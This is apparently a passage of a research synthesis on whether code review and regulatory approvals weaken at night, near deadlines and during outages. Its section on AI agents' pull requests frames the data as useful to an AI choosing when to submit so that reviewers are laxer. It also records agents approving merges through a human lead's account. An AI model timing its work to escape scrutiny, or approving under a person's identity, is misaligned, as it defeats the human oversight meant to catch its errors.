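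Eyolfson and colleagues found that fixes, which were riskier than other changes in Eclipse, made up almost the same share of commits at every hour, so they are unlikely to explain the higher bug rate at night. Inexperience doesn't fully explain it either. Less experienced developers made more of the commits between midnight and 2 AM in Linux, but the bug rate rose at night both for developers with less than two years on the project and for those with more. Experience mattered more than the hour, with average bug rates of about 30% for the newer group and 21% for the more experienced one.

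The researchers did not compare each developer's night-time commits with the same person's daytime ones, and named this as future work. The people who work at night may write buggier code at any hour, or work on harder parts of the system. Bug rates also vary with the kind of change. Linux maintainers select some commits for "stable" versions of the kernel, and these must be short, well tested and limited to one problem. The selected commits had a bug rate of 20.1%, against 25.8% for the rest, a gap nearly as large as the one between night and morning.

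*Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?* (Claes, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2018) examined the working hours of developers in 86 open-source projects and one Finnish company. About two thirds of the most active developers kept office hours, typically from ten to six. The rest committed mostly between noon and midnight, including at weekends. On average, 60% of a project's commits fell within its normal working hours, though the share ranged from 31% to 91%.

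Claes and colleagues found no practical difference in size between commits made inside and outside office hours, so size probably doesn't explain why night-time commits are buggier. The developers did differ, since Mozilla paid about 90% of the 101 leading Firefox developers who kept most closely to office hours, but only half of the 46 who worked most outside them. Saturday afternoon may be the most relaxed time of the week for an unpaid volunteer to write code, so a weekend commit in an open-source project is poor evidence of pressure, though it might be good evidence at a bank.

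They also mention a study by Prechelt and Pepper of one company's software, in which the most defect-prone hour was eight in the evening. PostgreSQL's bug rate was also above average from six to ten in the evening. Claes and colleagues suggest that the worst hours may mark the end of a working session, when a developer wants to finish and commits too early. If they are right, it would be more useful to know how long someone has been working than what time it is.

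### The rush before a release

Many projects collect changes for weeks and then release them together. Before each release, the team mainly fixes existing code during a stabilization period. A developer whose change isn't ready when that period starts has to wait for the next release.

Rahman and Rigby (2015), in *Release Stabilization on Linux and Chrome*, found a rush just before stabilization in both projects, even though both release often and regularly. Few changes were later reverted (removed), which is mildly reassuring, since many badly checked changes ought to lead to more reverts. But teams often repair a flawed change instead of removing it, and many flaws are found only after users have the new version. Eyolfson and colleagues found that Linux bugs were fixed an average of 1.4 years after they were introduced.

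Rahman and Rigby also found that small teams controlled the stabilization and that the original developers did little of the rework. A developer who rushes to meet the deadline gets the change into the release, while someone else does most of the repairs. That gives developers a reason to rush even when they know a hurried change is more likely to go wrong.

More is at stake in a rush to make a release when the wait for the next one is longer. Until March 2011, Mozilla released a major version of Firefox at most once a year, and afterwards it planned one every six weeks. In *Abnormal Working Hours*, Claes, Mäntylä and colleagues (2017) counted the comments that developers wrote when they submitted or reviewed patches. A weekend day had 49% as many comments as a weekday before the switch and 24% as many afterwards. Mozilla was also employing more of the developers by then, which could have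 moved work into the week. However, the fall was steeper among people with Mozilla email addresses, from 52% to 17%.

More frequent deadlines therefore coincided with less weekend work, perhaps because missing one no longer meant waiting up to a year for the next. Claes and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Khomh and others, which found that under the faster schedule Firefox did not have more bugs after release and developers fixed them sooner. These findings are averages over whole periods, so they could hide a bad final day before each release, and they don't show whether reviewers were less careful on that day.

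### A tired author or a tired reviewer

For Linux and Xorg, the recorded time is when the author saved the change on their own computer. Someone else may have reviewed it days later. A high bug rate at 2 AM could therefore mean that tired authors write worse code, as the sleepless students did, and that reviewers check it as carefully as any other code.

The Linux figures can't show whether changes written after midnight have more bugs because authors make more mistakes or because reviewers catch fewer, as a rough calculation illustrates. If reviewers stop half of all flawed changes, regardless of when they were written, and stop no sound ones, the bug rates imply that 37% of the changes submitted in the morning were flawed, and 45% of those from after midnight. If authors are instead equally careful at all hours, and 37% of their changes are always flawed, the same bug rates imply that the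 catch rate falls from 50% for morning changes to 29% for night-time ones. The records fit both explanations equally well, although the first involves no weakness in review and the second involves a serious failure of the approval gate.

The usual delay in review favours the first explanation. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (Kudrjavets, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) analysed 350,043 reviews from projects that use the review tools Gerrit or Phabricator. The median time from submission to approval was 42 hours on Gerrit and 16 hours on Phabricator. A change submitted at one in the morning that waits 16 hours is approved at five in the afternoon, and the reviewer may live in another time zone.

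PostgreSQL is a useful exception. Only 34 people, known as committers, could add code to the project. Most patches came from other developers, and a committer did the final review before adding them. The recorded time is when the committer added the patch. In *Do Time of Day and Developer Experience Affect Commit Bugginess?* (2011), an earlier version of the research, Eyolfson and colleagues argued that it was reasonable to hold the committer responsible for a patch, since the committer had presumably reviewed it. PostgreSQL's rates of 26.5% after midnight and 19.8% in the morning are therefore close to bug rates by hour of approval.

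These results are some, but not strong, evidence that late approvals let more bugs through. Other members of the project had already discussed each patch, and contributors were told in the project's guidelines to expect about three rounds of revision. A committer might also have finished reading a patch in the afternoon and added it after midnight, or have written it himself. With so few people, two or three who worked late and maintained the most difficult code could produce the whole pattern. The project recorded all times in UTC until September 2010, so the researchers had to use public information, such as mailing lists, to infer where each committer lived.

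### Finding the time of approval

A better study could use Gerrit or Phabricator, which record approvals separately from merges. The distinction matters on Phabricator, where someone has to merge an approved change by hand. Changes to the FreeBSD operating system took a median of about 10 hours from submission to approval and 58 hours from submission to merging, so using merge times in place of approval times would put many of those approvals on the wrong day. Gerrit normally merges a change automatically once it has enough approvals, so the two times are usually close.

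GitHub is a less promising source for open-source projects. It added formal reviews in 2016, but when Kudrjavets and colleagues looked at 100 random projects, only four used them, and not consistently. A recorded approval also may not involve a second person. The researchers discarded about 18% of the Gerrit reviews because people had approved their own changes.

Kudrjavets and colleagues measured how many hours each stage took, which does not show whether reviewers were less careful at particular times of day. Another of their results suggests a way to check. Reviewers approved changes in their first response less often as the changes grew longer, but more often again above about 180 lines. The researchers suspect that reviewers skim very long changes. If reviewers also skim at night, immediate approvals should be more common then, even among changes of the same length.

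In the comments that Claes and colleagues collected from Mozilla, "nit", which reviewers use to mark a minor criticism, was more likely to appear on weekdays than at weekends. Weekend reviewers may have been less thorough, or they may have concentrated on serious problems. But the comments came from code authors as well as reviewers, so "nit" would also become rarer if people did less reviewing at weekends, even if each review was as careful as usual.

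A direct test would combine these methods. Researchers could take approvals from Gerrit or Phabricator, work out the reviewer's local time, trace later bug fixes back to the approved changes, and compare the changes each reviewer approved by day with those the same reviewer approved at night. Claes and colleagues obtained local times for Mozilla by matching email addresses in its bug tracker with time zones in its code archive. This worked for only 1.8% of the people who had ever commented, but they had written 53% of the comments.

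If 5% of the 350,043 approvals took place between midnight and four, researchers would probably have enough data to detect a difference in bug rates of about one percentage point, or a somewhat larger one because each reviewer approves many changes. They would still have to account for reviewers choosing what to look at. A reviewer who leaves the difficult changes for the morning will have a low bug rate at night however sleepy he is.

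### Pull requests from AI agents

Several studies from 2026 use a large public collection called AIDev to compare pull requests written by people with those written by AI agents. The useful result for an AI system that could choose when to submit its pull requests would be whether reviewers treat them differently at different times.

*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether the time of submission affects approval. Its statistical models predict whether a project will merge a pull request, and how long that will take, from what is known when the request opens. The inputs included the hour and weekday of submission, the length of the description, the size of the change and the popularity of the project. However, the discussion of the results gives no separate effect for hour or weekday,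 so it does not show whether a pull request submitted on a Friday night is more likely to be merged.

All the inputs together were only modestly useful. Among pull requests with a final decision, the best model predicted the outcome correctly 92.0% of the time, while predicting that every one would be merged was right 91.8% of the time. The models were better at ranking pull requests by their chances of being merged. Given one merged and one rejected pull request, the best model gave the merged one the higher score about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The inputs explained 12% of the variation in time to merge. Pansuriya and colleagues think much of the rest depends on matters such as how busy reviewers are and when the next release is due.

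This suggests that the hour of submission has no large effect on acceptance across all projects combined, though it could still matter a good deal within one project. The study used UTC for all times, which mixes different reviewers' days and nights, so any effect of late-night reviewing would largely cancel out. A model of a single team in its local time could give a very different result.

Agents' pull requests had a slightly longer median time to merge than people's, and slightly more discussion. Pansuriya and colleagues suggest that reviewers may be inspecting AI-written code more cautiously. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) also measures the time from opening to decision for agents' pull requests. It does not use whether merged changes were later removed as a main outcome, because developers remove code for many reasons besides bugs. That is sensible, but it means a quick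 decision in the data could be either efficient or careless.

The time between a pull request's submission and its merge may not measure how long a reviewer took. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the same account submitted and merged the change in 77.5% of merged pull requests by AI agents, compared with 57.6% of those by humans. The developer who set the agent to work may have read some of these changes carefully before merging them, but others may have had no reader at all. The paper used 64 features to explain which pull requests were merged, in six groups such as the size of the change and the amount of discussion. None of the groups concerns the time of submission, and the paper does not report whether hour or weekday had an effect.

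Approval times have a similar problem once agents can submit approvals. At the company Manji describes, 71 of the 263 merges in the strictest period had no approval except one that an agent submitted through the technical lead's account. Most of the agents' approval commands ran a script that approved a change only if all its automated tests had passed. The time on such an approval shows when an agent ran the script, which could have been while the lead was asleep.

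The company's approval records could also mislead researchers. GitHub cancelled 106 approvals because the code had changed after the reviewer approved it, and in 29 of those cases someone had only brought it up to date with the main code. The changes then nearly always received a new approval. One engineer described re-approving unchanged code as "close to zero effort". A researcher who looked only at the final approval might see a decision made in seconds, late in the evening, although the engineer had read the code that morning.

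## Drug, patent and spending approvals near deadlines

Government offices that approve medicines, patents and large purchases record the date of each decision, which software projects often fail to do. Researchers can also compare those decisions with later safety warnings, foreign patent rulings or project ratings.

Even so, a bad decision near a deadline may be due to a harder case rather than a hurried reviewer, and hospital research shows that people easily confuse the two explanations.

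### The weekend effect in hospitals

Patients admitted to English hospitals at the weekend are more likely to die within 30 days than those admitted during the week. In 2015, government ministers treated this as a sign of poor weekend care and used it to argue for more senior doctors on duty.

Later work attributed much of the weekend difference in death rates to how sick the patients were. Meacock and colleagues (2017) counted everyone who came to an emergency department, including those whom doctors sent home, and found no higher death rate at weekends. Hospitals admitted fewer people at weekends, and those they admitted were sicker on average. Walker and colleagues (2017) found that blood test results for patients at Oxford's hospitals explained a large part of the weekend gap that age and diagnosis did not.

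In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people come to a hospital on a weekday. The hospital admits 250 of them, and 20 of those die. On a Sunday, an identical 1,000 people come, but the hospital sends home 50 of the milder cases it would have admitted on a weekday. The same 20 patients die, now out of 200, so the death rate among admitted patients is 10% instead of 8%, although nobody received worse care.

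Researchers studying any approval process could make a similar error. Before blaming reviewers for bad decisions near a deadline, they need to check whether the cases decided then already differed from those decided at other times.

### Drug approvals before a legal deadline

A company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug in the United States. The FDA had no real time limit until 1992, when Congress let it charge companies fees in return for faster reviews. It then had to decide 90% of applications for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, within six months, and 90% of the rest within 12 months. The 12-month limit fell to 10 months in 1997. Missing these targets would put tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk, but once a particular drug is late, the FDA has much less reason to hurry with it.

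*Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) reported that the FDA approved more drugs just before its deadlines and that those drugs later had more safety problems. FDA officials disputed the finding in the same journal that year.

The same group's follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), examined the timing of 1,034 approvals from 1950 to 2008. It estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug in a given month if the drug was still under review when the month began. For priority drugs under the new law, this chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Before the law, the chance of approval in the sixth month had been low.

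For other drugs, approvals peaked in the twelfth month, and the peak moved to the tenth when Congress shortened the limit. Harder cases can't explain that move, because nothing about the drugs would have made them two months quicker to assess once the law changed. The deadline clearly affected when the FDA approved drugs.

Whether it also made the approvals less safe is much less clear. Carpenter and colleagues studied 337 drugs submitted from 1993 onwards, comparing those approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at any other time. The deadline drugs had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons.

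These estimates are very imprecise because few drugs have such serious problems. The standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the increase in risk could be anywhere from modest to very large.

The hospital problem applies here too. A drug with an awkward safety question takes longer to review, so it is more likely to be undecided when the deadline approaches. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the year, the drug's priority status, how many drugs already treated the disease and how many the company had already won approval for. They also compared the deadline drugs with drugs approved after similarly long reviews before the 1992 law, and the direction of the result did not change. This is a good check because those earlier slow reviews would also have included drugs with awkward safety questions.

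FDA officials Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables (other differences between the drugs that could explain the result) and that the data contained several clear errors. With corrected data and more variables, they found no robust or statistically significant link between time limits and later safety problems.

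*Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) used the FDA's internal database to study 219 drugs submitted from late 1997 onwards. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, how close a drug's approval came to its target date did not predict later boxed warnings or safety withdrawals. Drugs that had a boxed warning at approval were 3.88 times as likely to get another one later. An existing warning shows that a drug was risky before anyone could have rushed the final decision. The main regressions in the 2012 paper did not include existing warnings.

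But the FDA's study is too small to rule out a real effect. Only 11 of its 219 drugs were later withdrawn. If half of the drugs were approved near a deadline, and those were twice as likely to be unsafe, about seven of the withdrawals would fall in that half and four in the other. Chance alone often produces a split like that. The FDA also had a stake in the result, though it had the better data. On this evidence, a harmful deadline effect is plausible but unproven.

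If hurried approval did cause harm, the problem probably arose at the end of the process, when the FDA settles the wording of a drug's label, which tells doctors the dose, the risks and who should not take the drug. A drug may have deserved approval but received a flawed label. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2003 survey by government inspectors in which FDA staff worried about a lack of time to debate applications and a rush to finish labels. Carpenter's group also found that the FDA consulted outside advisers on fewer drugs after the deadlines took effect.

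### December, month-ends and holidays

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) reports that drug approvals surged in December in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, though no law required it. December accounted for 15% of American approvals and 21% of those elsewhere, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. The FDA's reporting year ends in September, so an official quota would have produced a surge then instead.

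American approvals were also 45% more common from the 21st of the month onwards than in either of the earlier ten-day periods. That last period is only about 4% longer than the others on average.

The FDA approved more drugs than usual in the week before Thanksgiving, but regulators abroad did not. Approvals also rose before Lunar New Year in Asia, but not in America or Europe. Differences in the drugs themselves are unlikely to explain why approvals rose only in the countries about to go on holiday. Cohen and colleagues conclude that regulators were trying to finish pending work before the holidays.

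To see whether these approvals were worse, they counted reports of adverse effects, which are harms that a doctor, patient or company suspects a drug caused. They compared drugs for the same disease from the same year. The table shows their main estimates converted to percentages, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Drugs approved in | Extra reports, US | Extra reports, EU |
|---|---|---|
| December | 23% (0 to 51%) | 18% (6 to 32%) |
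| The last part of a month | 24% (8 to 42%) | 8% (0 to 17%) |

All four estimates have the same sign, though two of the intervals include zero. The true uncertainty is probably greater than the intervals suggest. Each observation is a drug paired with a disease, so a drug for three diseases appears three times, and the calculation accounts for similarities between drugs for the same disease but not for this repetition. In the figures from outside America, the approval date is when a database first listed the drug as registered or launched. Companies decide when to launch, so part of the foreign surge may have little to do with regulators.

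Cohen and colleagues tested for differences between the drugs more thoroughly than most researchers have. Popular drugs get more reports because more people take them, but the pattern in the American data held after they adjusted for market size. Drugs approved in December were no more novel in their chemistry or in how they acted on the body. They also had not spent unusually long under review, which is evidence against the idea that regulators saved the hardest cases for the end of the year.

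Companies might also have timed applications for their riskier drugs to get a hurried December review, which would mean submitting an ordinary application in February or a priority one in June. The researchers found that drugs submitted on this schedule had no more adverse effects than others, and possibly slightly fewer. The extra harm was among drugs that regulators approved in December, regardless of when the decisions were due.

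In years when December's share of approvals was nine percentage points higher, each American drug approved that month also had about 10% more reports. Overloaded reviewers could explain this, but so could several difficult drugs running late in the same year. The researchers had no access to rejection dates, so they couldn't tell whether rejections surged too, or calculate anything like a catch rate.

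They estimate that rushed reviews cause at least 1,400 deaths a year in America and Europe. The calculation assumes that each of 77 drugs approved in December drew 20% more than the usual 1,200 reports of suspected side effects, and that 7.6% of the extra reports were deaths. It counts all of those deaths as caused by the drugs, although the reports don't establish that. It also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a good drug sooner. The estimate is a reason to take the question seriously, but it is too rough to use as a death count.

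This is the strongest evidence from drug regulators that approval gets weaker at predictable times. It passes several versions of the hospital test, although an unrecorded difference in risk remains possible.

### Patent examiners and hurried rejections

Deadlines do not always make reviewers say yes. At the US Patent Office, they do the opposite.

Patent examiners decide whether an invention is new enough to deserve a patent. They must earn a certain number of work credits every two weeks, and they earn one by completing the first review of an application, whether they allow or reject it. *Procrastination in the Workplace* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2016) studied nearly two million applications filed between 2001 and 2012. Examiners completed almost half of their first reviews on the last day of the two-week period, compared with the 10% expected if they had spread them evenly over ten working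 days.

The researchers compared each examiner's last-day decisions with the same examiner's other decisions.

| Outcome | Last-day first reviews, compared with others |
|---|---|
| Allowed at the first review | 10 percentage points lower |
| Given a second non-final rejection after a first one | 1.4 to 2 points higher |
| Allowed in the end | 1.8 points lower |
| US patent also allowed in both Europe and Japan | 0.6 points lower |
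| Length of the whole examination | 50 days longer |

A drop of 10 points is large, since examiners allow only 11% of applications at the first review. Frakes and Wasserman explain the drop by the fact that a first rejection is quick and can be withdrawn later, so an examiner can earn the credit now and leave the real work for another week. An examiner who wrongly allows a patent can't correct the mistake later.

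The other rows support this explanation. The Patent Office treats a second non-final rejection as a sign of a poor first review, because the examiner had to add reasons missing from the first. Most of the difference in approvals disappears by the end of the process, and patents that began with a last-day review do almost as well abroad. The main harm from the rush is therefore delay, which Frakes and Wasserman think may explain up to 17% of the growth in the office's backlog.

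Supervisors normally assign applications to examiners at random, which rules out one kind of selection effect. But examiners choose the order in which they review them. They might leave borderline applications until the last day and then reject them to gain more time. Applications decided that day would then differ from earlier ones in their merits as well as in how carefully they were examined. Frakes and Wasserman accept that this could explain some of the pattern.

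When examiners started working from home, the share of first reviews they finished on the last day rose by seven percentage points. The type of applications showed no sign of changing, at least in the two characteristics checked. More examiners seem to have put off their work when a supervisor was less close at hand.

A 2011 rule change gave an even better test. The Patent Office kept the two-week quota but added bonuses based on the average number of days an examiner took. Frakes and Wasserman (2024), in *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives*, found that last-day reviews promptly fell by about half and that the difference in approvals between the last day and other days fell to practically zero. *Deadline Effects on Productivity*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the sample at more than seven million applications.

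A permanent difference between inventions could not have disappeared when the bonuses changed, so the pattern must have come from how examiners managed their time. The reform might have stopped them from rushing and also from saving borderline cases for the deadline, and the data don't fully separate these two effects.

The researchers also checked whether faster work was worse overall. They compared senior examiners, who could sign off their own decisions and so had more to gain from speed, with junior examiners, who had to wait for a supervisor. The senior examiners became faster relative to the junior ones, and the share of their decisions that disagreed with the European Patent Office did not rise. An office can apparently smooth out a deadline rush without making its decisions less accurate.

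### Spending before the money expires

Most American federal agencies lose any money they haven't committed by 30 September, the end of the financial year. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that agencies spend about 9% of the annual total in the last week, 4.9 times as much as in an average week during the rest of the year. The American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017) reports that the last month accounts for 16.5% of annual spending, about double an even share.

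Liebman and Mahoney assessed the spending using quality ratings for major federal computer projects, 686 of them according to AIwire (2014). NBER's *Use-It-or-Lose-It Budget Rules* (2014) reports that projects bought in the last week of the fiscal year were two to six times as likely to have a lower rating. AIwire also describes would-be contractors lining up outside agencies that week in case money came through.

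The selection problem is serious here. A sensible manager who can't predict the year's needs buys essentials early and keeps a reserve for emergencies. If none occur, the reserve goes to less useful projects in September, which would get lower ratings even if officials examined each proposal as carefully as ever.

A few agencies, such as the Justice Department, are allowed to keep unspent money for the following year. AIwire reports that these agencies had only a small increase in year-end spending on computer projects, and that the quality of those projects was above average. This makes it more likely that the expiry date, rather than something else about September, causes the larger increases and poorer projects at other agencies. It doesn't show that officials there read proposals less carefully. An official may read a proposal carefully, see that the project is mediocre, and approve it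 anyway because the money would otherwise expire.

Software reviewers may do the same before a release. A reviewer who notices an untidy shortcut might approve it because rejecting it would mean a six-week wait. More reading time would not prevent that approval, because the reviewer already knows about the shortcut.

### The end of a presidency and the end of a shift

American agencies also hurry to finish new regulations before a president leaves office, because the next president may abandon anything unfinished. A White House office reviews the important ones before they are issued, and Patrick McLaughlin, an economist, found that its reviews became shorter when regulations piled up at the end of a term. But the length of a review is a poor measure of care. The late regulations might have been simpler, or officials might have discussed them informally for months before the formal review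 began. The hospital test can't be applied without a measure of how many regulations were badly designed, so the result shows only that the office spends less time on each regulation when it has more of them to review.

Food inspections are closer to the case of a tired reviewer. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analysed thousands of visits to restaurants and other food businesses. Inspectors recorded fewer violations the more of the day they had spent inspecting, and also when a visit was likely to keep them at work past their usual finishing time.

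Inspectors may find fewer problems late in the day because the businesses they visit then are cleaner, perhaps because they leave easy visits until last. The link with each inspector's usual finishing time makes this less convincing as a full explanation, since that time doesn't affect how clean a kitchen is. A stronger test would send a second inspector, early in a shift, to a random selection of the same kitchens and count what the first had missed.

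A restaurant inspector typically works alone, finishes a visit within a working day and leaves with a list of faults. This is much more like code review than reviewing a drug application is. But the inspection is not a true approval gate, since the restaurant is usually already open.

### What applies to software changes

Decisions very probably bunch before deadlines in software too, since they do so in offices with different laws, staff and subjects, and even where the only deadline is a holiday. Rahman and Rigby found a comparable rush of changes before the stabilization periods of Linux and Chrome. A software team that counts finished work every two weeks has much the same arrangement as the Patent Office had before 2011.

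It is harder to predict which answer a hurried reviewer will give. In a drug agency, the number of new approvals is public and easy to praise, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. At the Patent Office, a quick rejection counts as finished work and can be corrected later. In both places, reviewers under pressure seem to have preferred the answer that let them finish the case with the least immediate risk to themselves.

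For a code reviewer, that answer is usually approval, because requesting changes means reading the code again, perhaps an hour later, and disappointing a colleague who wants to make the release. But if a company counts a request for changes as a completed review, and the next release is only a day away, a hurried reviewer may send more changes back. The approval rate would then fall near the deadline, as it did for patents, and the release might be no less safe.

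When a patent examiner rejects an application in a hurry, the damage is limited because the examiner will look at it again before anything takes effect. Software has no close equivalent. A hurried approval puts code into production within minutes, so customers are already using the change by the time it gets the second review that Google's guide requires after an emergency. For drugs, Cohen and colleagues suggest a safeguard closer to the Patent Office's, in which regulators would review some year-end approvals again early in January before letting them take effect.

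The size of these effects doesn't carry over to code review. A drug application can run to 100,000 pages, and the FDA has 300 days to review an ordinary one. If its staff rush the last two weeks, that affects about 5% of the time available. An engineer who starts reviewing a pull request ten minutes before a release may have to rush the whole review, so the harm could be much greater. But automated tests catch some code flaws however late it is, and engineers can often reverse a bad change the same day, while a dangerous drug can't be recalled from patients who have already taken it.

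Slow decisions also make it hard to time a proposal for when reviewers are likely to be lax. Companies can choose when to announce bad news, but a drug company that wants a December decision has to apply six or ten months earlier and hope that the FDA keeps to its schedule. A developer who wants approval on Friday evening can check who is on duty and open the pull request that afternoon. So the fact that drug companies don't time their applications strategically is weak evidence that no one will do so in software.

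## Changes made during outages and urgent patching

Most companies have a faster approval process for changes made during an outage or a rush to close a security hole, and their written rules let people skip some of the usual checks. A pull request opened on a Friday evening still has to go through the ordinary process.

### An emergency change, step by step

Suppose the online shop with the payment change starts losing card payments at nine on a Saturday evening. The engineer on call sees the alarms and declares an incident, which lets her use the shop's emergency procedure. She also proposes the emergency change, so the same person decides whether there is an emergency and what to do about it.

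She can roll back the software, which means reinstalling the previous version, or write a fix. She writes a 12-line fix and phones a colleague, who reads it for three minutes and approves it. Some companies also give a few people emergency powers. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes "break glass" procedures at the company, which carries internet traffic for many websites. These procedures let certain staff give themselves extra access to systems to fix a severe problem.

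The shop normally runs 15 minutes of automated tests on a release, then tries it on 1% of customers for 20 minutes. Tonight the engineer runs only the five minutes of tests that cover payments, then installs the fix for everyone. On Monday a colleague reads the fix properly, runs the skipped tests and checks that the outage justified the shortcut.

Approving a fix after only a quick check may well make sense during an outage. Suppose failed payments cost a shop £2,000 a minute and the full checks would take another 30 minutes, so waiting for them would cost £60,000. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that the quick check missed a serious flaw, that the full checks would catch half of such flaws, and that a flaw that got through would cost £200,000. The full checks would then save 0.2 × 0.5 × £200,000, or £20,000 on average, which is a third of the cost of waiting.

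The case for speed is even stronger for a rollback. The previous version was taking payments last week, so the chance of a serious flaw might be 2% instead of 20%, and the full checks would save only £2,000. But a rollback isn't always safe or possible, because the old version may not work with data the new one has altered.

The calculation changes once the worst is over. If the engineer gets most payments working by switching to a second card processor, the outage might cost only £200 a minute. Waiting half an hour for the full checks would then cost £6,000, which would be worth it. A rule that lets her use the emergency procedure until she closes the incident is therefore too lax for the cleanup changes she makes at the end.

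Security holes are harder to judge because nobody knows how much harm a delay will cause. Attackers may already be using the hole, or they may not find it for months.

### Cloudflare's killswitch

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare caused a 25-minute outage while protecting customers from a flaw in someone else's software. The outage affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic the company carries. Cloudflare (2025) published an account of it the same day.

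Earlier that week, the makers of React, a popular toolkit for building websites, had disclosed a critical vulnerability. Cloudflare's firewall checks requests to its customers' websites for attacks, and to do so it stored up to 128 kilobytes of each request in memory. Engineers began gradually rolling out a change that raised this limit to one megabyte, to protect as many React users as possible.

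During the rollout, the engineers noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Customers didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off using a configuration system that reaches every server within seconds.

They used a killswitch, a mechanism for quickly disabling a faulty firewall rule, to turn the tool off. Nobody at Cloudflare had applied it to a rule that runs a further set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, then tried to read the results of the rules it hadn't run, and crashed. The bug had been in the code for years. The change went out at 08:47 UTC, staff declared an incident at 08:50 after alarms went off, and they reversed the change at 09:11.

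The link to urgency is unusually well documented, because Cloudflare wrote that it "needed to get ahead of the attackers". But the engineers rolled out the urgent change, which protected customers, gradually and used the fast route for housekeeping. Trying the killswitch on a few servers first would very likely have exposed the bug, and the only significant downside would probably have been a delay to the larger size limit.

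The engineers followed the company's written procedure for the killswitch, so the weakness was in the rules. Cloudflare released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, and its systems could automatically undo a release if something went wrong. It had no such stages for configuration changes. Neither of Cloudflare's accounts describes who approved the killswitch or how closely anyone looked at it, so the outage is not evidence of a careless reviewer. Even a careful reviewer could easily have missed a bug in old code that the change didn't touch.

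Cloudflare already knew the danger of sending a change to its whole network at once, because an automatic update to its bot-detection system had gone out that way on 18 November and caused an outage of more than two hours. The company had started work on gradual rollouts for configuration changes but hadn't finished. After the December outage, it blocked all changes to its network until it had better ways to stage and reverse them.

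Stricter controls can also hinder repairs during an outage. In both incidents, Cloudflare's security systems kept engineers from the tools they needed. The company therefore plans to require more checks for configuration changes and to make emergency ("break-glass") access faster.

### Security fixes that need fixing

In December 2021, a severe flaw became public in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of Java programs use to keep logs. Attackers could take over a computer by getting a program to log a specially written line of text. The volunteers who maintain Log4j quickly released a fix, but it left some unusual configurations exposed, and they had to release another version within days.

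Haste may have caused the gap in the first fix. The publicity may explain why people found the gap so soon, since security experts worldwide were examining the new code. A similar gap in an obscure program might have gone unnoticed for months.

Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, estimated how often security fixes fail. They collected 4,080 fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects, then searched each project's history for later commits that mentioned the same vulnerability or the original fix. They excluded cases where developers had finished within 24 hours, which left 440 vulnerabilities with more than one commit.

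They read a random 50 of these. In 26 cases, the original fix had only partly closed the vulnerability. In 17 it had introduced a new error, and four cases had both problems. Applied to all the vulnerabilities, these shares suggest that about 7% of security fixes are incomplete and about 5% introduce new errors. With only 50 cases, sampling error alone gives ranges of roughly 5 to 9% and 3 to 7%.

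The true rates are probably higher, because the search missed any repair whose description didn't mention the vulnerability or the earlier fix. Developers also took a long time to notice the problems, with a median gap before the next commit of about six months for incomplete fixes and one month for harmful ones.

These are not failure rates for hurried fixes. Developers had fixed 79% of the vulnerabilities by the time they became public, so most fixes were not made under pressure from attackers who had read an announcement. About a quarter of the vulnerabilities still open at that point remained open 30 days later, which also suggests little urgency.

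Li and Paxson had the dates to compare fixes written before and after a vulnerability became public, but they did not report failure rates for the two groups. Their 50 hand-checked cases would probably include only about ten from after disclosure, too few for a useful comparison. The 24-hour rule would also hide some failures. If a developer releases a bad emergency fix in the morning and repairs it by the evening, the rule counts the two commits as one successful fix.

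It isn't clear that security fixes fail more often than other fixes. Li and Paxson cite one study that found 9% of bug fixes were bad in three Java projects, and another that found 15 to 25% were bad in several versions of Linux. Security fixes are shorter, with a median of 7 changed lines against 16 for other bug fixes, so they may be easier to check. If haste does make security fixes worse, their small size could hide the effect.

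*Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) identifies three common causes of incomplete fixes: the developer is misled by the surface symptoms of a crash, overlooks similar code elsewhere, or makes a new mistake in the fix. A hurried developer seems especially likely to overlook similar code, because the fix already works where the problem was reported. A hurried reviewer who reads only the changed lines won't see that code either.

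### The outages of November 2026

*Incidents in the news*, from the software-failure blog Surfing Complexity, lists nine large organisations that had outages between 12 and 17 November 2026. Some officials quickly blamed a rush to fix flaws that AI had found.

The theory was reasonable because on 21 October the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency had told organisations to immediately patch PHP, a programming language behind most websites. According to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*, AI had helped researchers find two critical flaws in PHP, and the agencies advised anyone who couldn't install the fixes to take affected systems offline.

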